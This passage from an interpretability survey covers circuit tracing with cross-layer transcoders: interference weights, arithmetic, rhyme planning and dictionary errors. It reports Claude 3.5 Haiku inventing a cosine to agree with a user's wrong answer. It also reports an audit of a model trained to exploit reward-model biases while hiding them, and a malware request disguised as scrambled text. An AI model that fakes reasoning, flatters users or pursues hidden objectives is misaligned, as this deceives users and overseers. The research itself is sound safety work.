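The leading explanation is interference, a side effect of superposition. The features' vectors are not all at right angles to one another, so a feature's output overlaps with the directions that unrelated features respond to.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies small networks that must pass features through a narrow layer. In one arrangement, five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose the network only has to copy each feature to its own output. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other four. With vectors of length 1, the actual weights to the others are the cosines of the angles between the features, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only one feature is active at a time, a threshold removes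 these unwanted effects, but someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the features strongly inhibit one another.

Training a second network from a different random start helps to distinguish useful weights from interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly found that the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

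Something similar seems to happen in the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from the addition graphs and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. These connections may matter on some rare text outside the sample, but otherwise they have no effect, because an inactive source feature adds nothing to its target.

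An attribution graph avoids most of this problem by including only features that are active on the prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly give this as the main reason they and their colleagues turned to attribution graphs.

### Correcting weights by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to correct the weights themselves. Their measure is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

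TWERA(i → j) = V(i, j) × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

V(i, j) is the virtual weight from source feature i to target feature j, E is an average over a large sample of tokens, and a_i and a_j are the two features' activations. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted towards tokens where the target is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears, however large V is. When the researchers sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. A feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts dropped out.

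TWERA can also overcorrect. For example, a connection with a virtual weight of only 0.01 has a TWERA of 0.5 if its source averages 50 on the relevant tokens. A connection with a weight of 0.2 and an average of 2 has a TWERA of 0.4, so it ranks lower even though its weight is twenty times as large. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights had strong TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features tend to occur together in the sample. TWERA also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active while the other is.

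### Measuring interference in a one-layer model

Until August 2026, nobody had shown that a particular virtual weight in a trained transformer was harmful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, made this possible by training a model small enough to test weights individually. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They described its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There are about 331 million of these weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

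They used two measures. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to output token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. A large weight can have very low effectiveness if its target is never a plausible next token when the source is active. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, when the weight is removed. If removing a weight makes predictions better, its helpfulness is negative and the weight is harmful.

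In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The damage is small because the weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which make sense. This example is unusually clear evidence of interference because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly labelled feature can't be the explanation.

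A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. Those of a feature for Chinese text, for example, promoted Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. Across the model, however, Turner, Wu and Batson found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were almost all helpful, though moderately effective weights were still a mix of helpful and harmful.

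The trained model's loss was 3.38 nats. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised it by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more.

Still, many useful weights remained. Of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better filter would not reduce that number much, and that progress depends on finding different units in which the same computation needs fewer connections. Interference therefore only partly explains why the general circuits are hard to read.

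Both measures take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model. Effectiveness gives results quite similar to those of measures like TWERA, which need less compute, and this supports using them for now. Other researchers are trying to learn the filter or prevent the problem. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a learned ranking of the weights in the 2025 toy model. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the complete model. A LessWrong post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, proposes training the dictionary so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Its author calls the preliminary results moderately encouraging.

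### Testing an algorithm on many prompts

Experiments on other kinds of text can also show whether a traced step is general. The "_6 + _9" feature, for example, is active in some academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the feature with "_9 + _9", Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

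In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested a complete algorithm across whole families of prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model answers that question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't count around a circle of twelve, even though it represents months on a circle.

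The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues trained a procedure to find the part of the residual stream that holds the result. When they moved this part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Across many such pairs, it gave the expected month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. When they moved the result from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. On month questions the model had answered incorrectly, the same test recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the addition had worked and the mistake came in converting the sum to a month.

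They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. All the tasks use these neurons, which fall into groups that track the sum with different periods. For example, a group with period 10 tracks the sum's last digit, and one with period 2 tracks whether it is odd or even. The last-digit group resembles the last-digit path in Haiku, but the models are different, so neither result confirms the other.

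Llama's neurons can also avoid the parallelogram constraint. Each one multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth function. Suppose both weighted sums are −2 on 1 + 4, 2 on 2 + 3, and 0 on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Without the smooth function, their product would be 4 on the two problems whose answer is 5, and 0 on the other two. A transcoder of such a model may therefore need lookup features for what the original neurons do in one step.

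Anthropic researchers later raised a related objection to their own description in an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread site. They called the lookup-table account accurate in some sense but highly inefficient, and said it missed key structure in the model. A lookup table needs 100 entries for the ordered pairs of last digits alone. If the model represents numbers in a regular shape, such as the helix other researchers have found, one simple transformation could handle many pairs at once. The Anthropic researchers proposed replacing MLPs with a small selection of such transformations on each input.

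Another test of generality is whether the same neurons matter when a problem is written in different ways. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identifies neurons that are important for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems alike. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per late layer, and replacing the rest of the layer's neurons with their averages, nearly restored full performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing as many random ones had little effect. The experiments left attention and the earlier layers intact, so they don't show how the model selects addition as the operation or which numbers to add.

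### Wrong labels on a simple task

When Ameisen and colleagues compared their labels with the operand plots, they found many mistakes. They had labelled one "_6 + _9" feature as "sum = _5" because, in the ordinary text they used, the number that followed ended in 5. A "sum = _5" feature would also be active on 27 + 48, but a "_6 + _9" feature would not. The wrong label would have left the lookup step out of the explanation, even though every connection in the graph was correct.

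They also had trouble telling apart features that represent approximate size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but only because those numbers were common in the data.

Researchers can't make an operand plot for refusals or unfamiliar names, because nobody can list all the relevant inputs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" cover features with different roles at different depths. Some might detect a particular kind of harm and others combine those detections, just as the "sum = _5" label covered both a lookup step and its result.

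## Rhymes planned ahead and sums worked back from a hint

The strongest evidence that tracing can explain more than arithmetic comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to the methods paper. In it, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT of 30 million features.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and these two groups together promote "Austin". This suggests that Haiku is not just recalling a similar sentence it memorized. The Dallas features also connect directly to "say Austin" features, so a shortcut seems to work alongside the two-step route.

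To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features, taken from the same question asked about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". The researchers had to insert the Byzantine features at eight times their original activation, compared with twice for the two American states, perhaps because an empire fits less naturally into a circuit about states.

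### Candidate rhymes at the line break

Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph for "rabbit" back to the newline token after the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These seem to be the ordinary features for the two words rather than features specialized for planning. The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then find a word that fit at the end.

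The researchers changed features at the newline and measured how Haiku would then finish "His hunger was like a starving":

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", insert "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14% |
| Suppress the "it" sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, insert the "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

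Inserting "green" worked only at the newline. The same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

The candidate words also influence the words that come before them. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons that end in a noun. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

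Results for the whole second line are less clear. In 500 samples without any intervention, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and only 22% in "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" reduced its share to 2%, but it didn't increase the share of "habit", which fell to 26%, while "it" rose to 44%. Inserting "green" while suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" had a much clearer effect, with 73% of lines ending in "green".

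To test this in other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the inserted word but no longer rhymes. This shows that features at the newline can control the last word, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do. The interventions on the carrot couplet also used activations of up to 15 times the usual maximum. The evidence that these features normally control the last word comes from the graphs, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacks the features for the other half or Haiku doesn't always plan.

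### Planning in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it and have looked for the same behaviour in open models instead. In the joint report from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues say that replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that the behaviours in small models were often less exciting.

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it. They tested short-range planning with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest Qwen-3 model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than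 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", and setting such planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely.

The same models did little backward planning when writing couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the new and the original second lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme in each. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the new lines did not lead up to it any better than those in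 the original lines.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used simpler tools on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the coming rhyme from the residual stream at the newline. This worked well in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models use this information, they replaced the activations at the newline with those from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". Replacing them at every layer made 67% of the second lines rhyme with the new word in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% in the other 13 models. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line for the rhyme, even where a probe could also find it at the newline.

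In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the newline. This is good independent evidence that a newline can play the role it seems to play in Haiku, although it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The evidence is also about the sound of the rhyme, so it doesn't confirm that a model considers particular words or writes the line to end on them.

Smaller models give conflicting results. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues could change the rhyme by steering at the newline in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B improvises on the same rhyming task.

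*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) made the most direct attempt to repeat the newline experiment with open CLTs, but changes at the newline did not affect the rhyme in any of the models. This is weak evidence about Haiku, because the models were up to a thousand times smaller and their dictionaries ten to two thousand times narrower. The study also picked features by the words they promote, without tracing back from a finished line, so it could have missed a plan stored in any other form.

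The dictionary also limits where researchers can look for planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched for similar groups of features for types in computer code and for cooking, and found none distinct enough to test. Rhymes probably have their own features because poems are common in training data. A model may plan in other areas in ways this method can't detect.

### Working back from a user's answer

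Haiku's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its answer, as its account of 36 + 59 did. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in a harder calculation. They asked Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and round down, and told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that 5 times this was about 4, and that the user was right. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

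The researchers compared the graph for the digit 8 in "0.8" with graphs for two similar prompts in which Haiku also wrote an 8:

| Calculation | User's answer | Haiku's written step | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × √0.64, rounded down | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8 | The square root of 64 is 8 |
| 5 × cos(23423), rounded down | None | A calculator gives −0.8939 | No visible calculation |
| 5 × cos(23423), rounded down | 4 | The cosine is about 0.8 | 4 divided by 5 is 0.8 |

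In the square root case, the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches the traced computation. In the second case, Haiku has no calculator and the graph suggests that it guesses, though the researchers can't rule out a calculation that the dictionary missed. In the third, Haiku uses the user's answer, 4, and the 5 it is about to multiply by to work out which cosine would lead to that answer.

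Suppressing features along this path supports the explanation. Without suppression, Haiku gave the digit 8 a probability of 67%. Suppressing either the "5" or the "divide by 5" features made 4 the most likely digit, as if Haiku were copying the user's answer without dividing it.

The researchers also varied the answer the user claimed. When the user claimed 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively and agreed with the user each time. It reached the correct answer, 3, only when the user supplied it, and even then it gave a false cosine. On the square root, Haiku always calculated 0.8 and ended up with 4, although when the user claimed 3, it first wrote that its original calculation was wrong.

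This last test needs no graph, and on its own it would have established that Haiku was adjusting the cosine to fit the hint. The graph also reveals the intermediate division and gives researchers a way to intervene on it. It does not show why Haiku used the hint, because the frozen attention patterns hide the reason it attended to the user's 4. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result before they started. It remains open whether tracing could detect unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, where nobody knows what to look for.

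### A goal that the investigators already knew

The same limitation applies to their work on a model with a hidden goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), had trained a version of Haiku to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It first learned about these biases from invented documents describing an Oxford study that had supposedly found them, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded it for acting on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. It also began to act on biases that this further training had left out.

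Lindsey and colleagues trained a new dictionary of 10 million features for this model and found one that represents the biases described in the study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject, although they had expected it to be active only where a bias was relevant. When they presented the same questions without the conversation format, it was active in one of 100. The model seems to have linked the idea of these biases to the role of the assistant.

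Graphs then connected this feature and several related ones to the model's odd behaviour:

- After a one-line poem, the model often added a verse about the task of writing it. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, 42% of its continuations advised the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and 0%, based on 50 samples.
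- Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly, and stronger paths ran from ordinary cooking features, as if training had also built in a direct habit.

The soup is a useful result because someone who was looking only for the hidden goal could easily have missed the second mechanism.

But the investigators knew the goal from the start. Several of them, including Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson, had helped create and audit the model. Their dictionary had also been trained partly on the invented documents, which made it more likely to contain a feature for the biases. The case shows that tracing can help explain how a known goal affects behaviour, but not whether it would have uncovered an unknown one. In a separate exercise, Anthropic asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded.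 In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outside researchers can now run such tests.

If Lindsey and colleagues used their method to check a model's safety and found nothing wrong, they would treat this as only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily miss the computation that mattered.

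### How the cases were selected

Lindsey and colleagues drew their published cases, which also include refusals and invented facts, from their successes, and they call these cases a biased sample. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. They claim only that the mechanisms exist in these examples, not that Haiku usually plans its rhymes or works backwards from hints.

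The researchers labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to choose which cases to study before running those experiments. These precautions make the individual cases more reliable because it's harder to adjust an explanation to fit the results, but they don't correct for the prompts the researchers left out.

The researchers had also applied the method only to short prompts, of up to about a hundred tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of work.

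The published diagrams leave out most of each graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces three simple facts, such as the capital of Peru, in English, French and Chinese. The diagrams for these facts show 0.8–2.6% of all nodes, and 10–58% of the paths run through those nodes. Some omitted features are routine, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about numbers, but even the graphs chosen for publication contain significant contributions from error nodes.

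Tracing gave little insight when an answer didn't depend on one crucial token, when the model copied an earlier word, or when the internal reasoning had many steps, because each step loses information. It was also poor at explaining why a model did not do something. For obscure names or disguised language, the dictionary often lacked the relevant features, and error nodes dominated the graph.

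## A refused request in scrambled text, and the computation a dictionary misses

One of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published explains almost nothing. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in a prompt that had scrambled letters and erratic capitals in much of its wording, and Haiku refused. The graph has refusal-related features active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show how Haiku recognized the request as harmful.

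The method works better on requests in plain words. For example, Haiku's virtual weights connect features for specific kinds of harm to more general "harmful request" features. Something similar may happen with the scrambled request, but the graph provides no evidence either way. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to disguise their requests, so safety researchers would particularly want an explanation of this case.

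### Why unusual text produces large errors

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training selects them to reduce the average error over a large sample of text. A feature that helps on one token in a thousand reduces this error 10,000 times as much as a feature that helps equally on one token in ten million, so training is far more likely to produce the first. Scrambled words are rare, and the tokenizer cuts them into fragments that seldom appear together. The model has to work out the words from these fragments, but the dictionary probably has few features that represent this computation.

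Low error on the training text also doesn't guarantee low error on other text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a dictionary that perfectly reproduced every MLP output in its training data might have learned a different function, one that matches the MLPs only on that data.

A single missing feature can stop a trace. Suppose the scrambled letters activate a feature for the recovered word, which activates a "harmful request" feature, which activates a refusal feature. If the dictionary has no feature for the recovered word, that information ends up in the error node. The edge into "harmful request" then starts at the error node, so the trace can't reach the letters, even if the dictionary describes them well.

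Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. It is a particular risk for per-layer transcoders when a model amplifies one concept over several layers, as with the seven Copenhagen features described earlier. If a dictionary had an independent 90% chance of containing each of seven features, it would have a 48% chance of containing them all (0.9⁷). A CLT can represent the whole chain with one feature, so it would have a 90% chance of containing the chain.

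### How much the largest dictionaries miss

The 10-million-feature dictionary for the 18-layer model activates an average of 88 features per token (its L0) and has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature dictionary for Haiku has an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. Haiku's dictionary uses more than twice as many features per token but fails to reconstruct nearly twice as large a share of the MLP outputs. On a 50-token prompt, these averages would give about 4,400 feature nodes for the 18-layer model and 11,750 for Haiku, before pruning.

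Larger dictionaries did better on both models. In the 18-layer model, the error fell while L0 stayed about the same. In Haiku, the error and L0 both fell, but only because the researchers raised the sparsity penalty as the dictionary grew. They also trained larger dictionaries for longer, so the improvement came from both size and training.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, isolated the effect of dictionary size. They trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, on the same amount of text each time and set the exact number of active features in each run. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by about 11% of its previous value, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. This extrapolation is very rough because the experiments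 covered only a fourfold range of sizes, but it suggests that enlarging the dictionary alone is an inefficient way to remove error nodes.

The error also varies between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same 10 active features per token, the error was 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15–19 and less than 4% in the last layer. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, 2026). In one 12-layer version of CLIP, their best CLT missed at most 4% of the variance in the first and last layers but about 14% in the worst of the later middle layers. Middle layers also tend to contain more abstract features, so a trace is often least accurate in the layers where the steps researchers most want to see probably happen.

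### How errors build up across layers

The CLT's average error is 11.5%, but when it replaces every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matches the original's only 50% of the time. Small errors can compound to this extent. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs had an independent 4% chance of changing the prediction, it would remain unchanged only 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷).

Real errors are not independent. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it reads a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. A small error can push a feature's input across its threshold, and the feature then writes the wrong amount to every later layer it affects. The attention heads also compute their patterns from the altered stream, so they may read from different tokens.

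The choice of test prompts affects the 50% figure too. Including the easy tokens that Ameisen and colleagues left out would probably have raised it. But the test also left out every token the model got wrong, and it used ordinary public text similar to the dictionary's training data. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the dictionary handles scrambled requests or the model's mistakes.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced several MLPs at once and let the errors build up. Their CLTs captured about 85–95% of the variance in CLIP's MLP outputs on average, but replacing the MLPs at every token preserved image classification mainly in the later layers. They could replace the MLPs in all layers without harming classification if they did so only at the token CLIP uses to summarize the image.

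### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", using two kinds of dictionary with 10 million features each:

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

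The completeness scores are similar because they measure each step separately, while the replacement score falls with every step where some input comes from an error node.

The CLT's higher replacement score may come mostly from its shorter paths. If a share c of the input is readable at each step, about cᵈ is left after d steps. On the earlier capital-city analogy, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Using the completeness scores above as c gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the actual replacement scores. The close match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

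The CLT also has an advantage on other prompts. On their set of 260 test prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT was the biggest improvement in method, while adding features brought large but diminishing returns. In the joint report from five organisations, published in August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. They found that CLTs generally achieved better replacement scores at the same sparsity, even when both had the same number of parameters, and described per-layer transcoders as worse, but not dramatically so.

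### What a dictionary costs

A CLT is much larger than a per-layer transcoder because its features have more decoder vectors. In a 36-layer model with the same number of features in each layer, each CLT feature has an average of 18.5 decoder vectors instead of one. For a given number of features per layer, the number of decoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

The larger Gemma 2 model took 18 times as much training compute as the smaller one in the figures given earlier, partly because its run has 2.5 times as many features and uses three times as much text. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given quality.

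Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing time. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP, and Lindsey and colleagues report that saving these for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, even for the small Llama model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that compresses this data. In one run with 300 million tokens, it reduced about 20 terabytes of activations to around 4. The main saving comes from storing each number in 8 bits, which introduces a 12.5% error into the data.

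With this library, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report that their dictionaries for this model and GPT-2 leave about 20–30% of the variance unexplained and reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95.

Only a few hundred features are active on each token, but a simple training program still multiplies the decoder vectors of all the inactive ones by zero. Zhuo and colleagues skipped these multiplications and reduced communication between GPUs, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

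Lindsey and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of a CLT with fewer parameters by making features share weights across layers. One such design performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. With an added linear connection, it matched CLTs of that size, though the team was still investigating why.

### Better reconstructions that don't improve the graph

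The August 2025 tests also compared JumpReLU with two other rules for deciding which features are active. ReLU uses a threshold of zero, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. All three worked reasonably well. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed careful tuning, because the settings for sparsity and learning rate affect one another. Poor settings produced many dead features, which never activate.

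Lindsey and colleagues warn that a common remedy for dead features can give a false impression of improvement, because some of the revived features contribute nothing meaningful.

They found a clearer mismatch when they added skip connections to per-layer transcoders. A skip connection is a linear route from the MLP's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2, it reduced the reconstruction error at the same sparsity but didn't improve the replacement score. They attribute this to the skip connection also passing on errors from earlier layers. These errors lower the reconstruction error by helping to reproduce the MLP's output, but the replacement score counts any influence that begins in them as unexplained. On the Llama model, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, but less than switching to a CLT.

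Lindsey and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-2 dictionary to make the replacement model's predictions more like the original's. They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if the output probabilities are identical:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance not reconstructed | 22.6% | 23% |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

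The predictions improved considerably, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the graph's influence can be traced to the prompt, fell slightly. The drop comes from one experiment with a dictionary that had skip connections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that weighting reconstruction error more heavily during fine-tuning might have prevented it.

This kind of training also calls for caution more generally, because it rewards a correct output however the dictionary produces it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that dictionaries trained only to match the model's outputs route computation differently and vary with the random starting point. For circuit tracing, a better prediction reached by a different route can be worse than an error node that marks what the dictionary failed to capture.

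Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score but found the results unstable and noisy, so they continued to train on reconstruction error as a substitute.

### Tracing models that work with images

Models that read or generate images also test dictionaries, because their activations differ from those of ordinary text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that accepts images and text. An encoder turns each image into 256 image tokens, which pass through the same layers as the text. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders on images and text, which took about 60 hours on eight H100s.

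In one experiment, the model was given a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to match Earth. Another graph suggests why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. General features for hands strongly promote "five" and overwhelm the features that count what is in the picture.

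These results are weaker evidence than the interventions on Haiku because Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The Mars experiment therefore shows how that version behaves, but the original model could respond differently.

The transcoders trained on images and text had lower errors in every layer than those trained on text alone. But the researchers measured each kind's errors on data like its own training data, so the comparison doesn't show that adding images makes a better dictionary. The mixed data may be easier to reconstruct. Their graphs also contained many near-duplicate visual features, which they attribute partly to using per-layer transcoders.

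Visual features are also hard to label because image tokens don't correspond to words. Yang and colleagues used maps of where the image encoder attends, but these sometimes missed the relevant part of the picture. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100. Collecting examples for the roughly 1,000 features in a graph took another 20 GPU-hours.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. The part they traced processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The same layers run at each step, first on near-random noise and later on an almost finished picture, so they gave each transcoder the current step as an input. Without this input, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error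 or needed several times as many active features.

Each of their graphs explains the input to one feature, at one position and one step, rather than a whole image. For targets in the text stream, readable features accounted for 84% of the input. For targets in the image stream, they accounted for only 46%, and error nodes accounted for 30%. The error nodes also include features the researchers didn't trace further, so not all of that 30% is due to the dictionary. They limited each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which took about 40 minutes.

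The graphs still led to predictions that held up when Mazur and colleagues changed features during generation. Across 20 image features, the text stream's average share of influence fell from 90% in the first step to 5% in the last. If the graphs are right, changing a text feature should matter only early on. Suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

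In another test, they asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model often draws in red. They compared several ways of choosing which features to suppress, on eight prompts with 30 images each:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| "Red" only | 56% | 0% |
| "Red" and three that are often active with it | 77% | 22% |
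| "Red" and three from its graph | 82% | 14% |

The difference between 77% and 82% is not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage over the simpler choice was that it destroyed fewer objects. Even so, a graph with large error nodes can evidently guide an intervention, as long as the readable part includes the features that matter.

### Which measures predict a useful graph

Reconstruction error is a reasonable guide when comparing dictionaries of the same design. In the August 2025 tests, it correlated closely with the replacement score, but designs with and without skip connections followed different trends. The comparison that Zhuo and colleagues made on Qwen3-8B-Base shows how it can mislead when the design or L0 changes:

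| Method for choosing active features | L0 | Error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK over all layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
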